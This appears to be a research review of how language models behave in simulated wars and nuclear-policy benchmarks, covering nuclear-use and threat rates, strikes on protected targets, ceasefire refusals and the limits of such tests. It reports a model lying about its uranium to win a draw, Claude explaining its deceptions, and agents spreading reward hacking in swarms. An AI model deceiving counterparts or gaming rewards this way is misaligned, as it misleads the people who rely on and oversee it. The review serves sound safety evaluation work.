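Models choose nuclear weapons much less often when there is no score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

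The answers were also unstable. The team asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

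Even the language of the question can affect how restrained a model is. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model the same fictional crisis in different languages, with a nuclear-armed country facing an enemy that cannot retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. An inspector who tested an agent in only one language could easily misjudge its restraint.

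### Choosing targets

Most limits in war concern what an army may attack, not whether it uses nuclear weapons. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often models choose targets that the laws of war protect. In each simulation, six invented nations, all run by the same model, fought an air war for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a railway station or a power plant, which serve both civilians and the military and may be lawful to attack. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

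Two of Drinkall's four measures count the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. The other two estimate the civilian deaths expected from such strikes, on average and for the worst strike in each simulation. Drinkall based these estimates on three past attacks on each type of target, which gave 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 |
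|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about a third | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, turns 1 to 4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, turns 10 to 14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

LLaMA-3.1 also chose the worst single strikes. For comparison, American commanders in the 2003 invasion of Iraq reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president for a strike expected to kill 30 civilians.

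The models mostly avoided civilian targets. A simulation contained 252 choices if every nation used all its actions, and picking at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4 percent of cases, yet two thirds of its simulations included at least one such strike. An agent with a small chance of breaking a limit on each decision can still be nearly certain to break it at some point in a war. The rise in expected deaths also means a short test would make the models look safer than a long one.

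Drinkall cautions that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. There is no human baseline. The three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Agreements inside the games

A few simulations let models make agreements. In Ricci's *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches on a small board. Each side tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear weapon. The models can agree to a ceasefire, which the game's software enforces by blocking conventional attacks for three turns. Either side can still launch a nuclear weapon during the ceasefire, but this uses extra uranium.

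The models refused 43 of the 46 ceasefires. Ricci argues that they did so because a ceasefire protects an opponent while it finishes its bomb. The ceasefires were binding but did not cover nuclear weapons, and nuclear launches decided 46 of the matches. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how models would treat a limit that covered those weapons.

One match did end in an agreed peace, after DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had 24 units of uranium, told GLM 5.2 that it had 25, enough for a bomb. Neither side can see the other's uranium in this game, so GLM 5.2 could not check the claim, and it accepted a draw.

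Models may be more open to conditional limits. Jensen and colleagues asked models whether a state should cooperate with various arms control agreements, and two of them rejected cooperation about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions and added the option "none of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, much as a program in a program game can.

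No published wargame appears to let language models bind themselves to a limit on force that the other side can inspect. The experiments in which models read each other's programs used simple abstract games, and the surrogate-goal experiments had no opponent to convince. Payne's game would be a good place to start. Each side could switch on software that stops it from escalating beyond what it signaled, and its opponent could see whether the software was on. Researchers could then test whether models use the software and whether their opponents hold back in return.

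### From a simulated war to a weapon

Language models that play leaders in simulated wars partly follow the roles researchers write for them. Payne's instructions describe one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and several of the passages in which Gemini calls its unpredictability a tool come from games where it played that leader. The assigned role doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because Payne had them play both sides and found that each kept its distinctive style. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before.

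The reasoning that models write down is also weak evidence of why they act. Chupilkin treats it as text that the experiment's instructions produced and that may not reveal a hidden state of mind. Claude's explanations of its deceptions therefore show that it can describe such a strategy, but they do not prove that the strategy caused its choices.

Small samples make good behavior especially hard to establish. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if those appearances were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent per appearance, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. More runs would narrow that range for Payne's scenarios, but they would not show what Claude would do in a crisis Payne did not write or one it believed was real.

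A fielded system would also differ from a model that picks options from a list. It would have its own instructions, data and tools, and perhaps further training. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. It would have to identify real targets with imperfect sensors, and officers might overrule it or follow its advice without much thought. It might also work alongside thousands of other agents, whereas most of these simulations have one model per side. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that among AI agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, though that study did not concern force.
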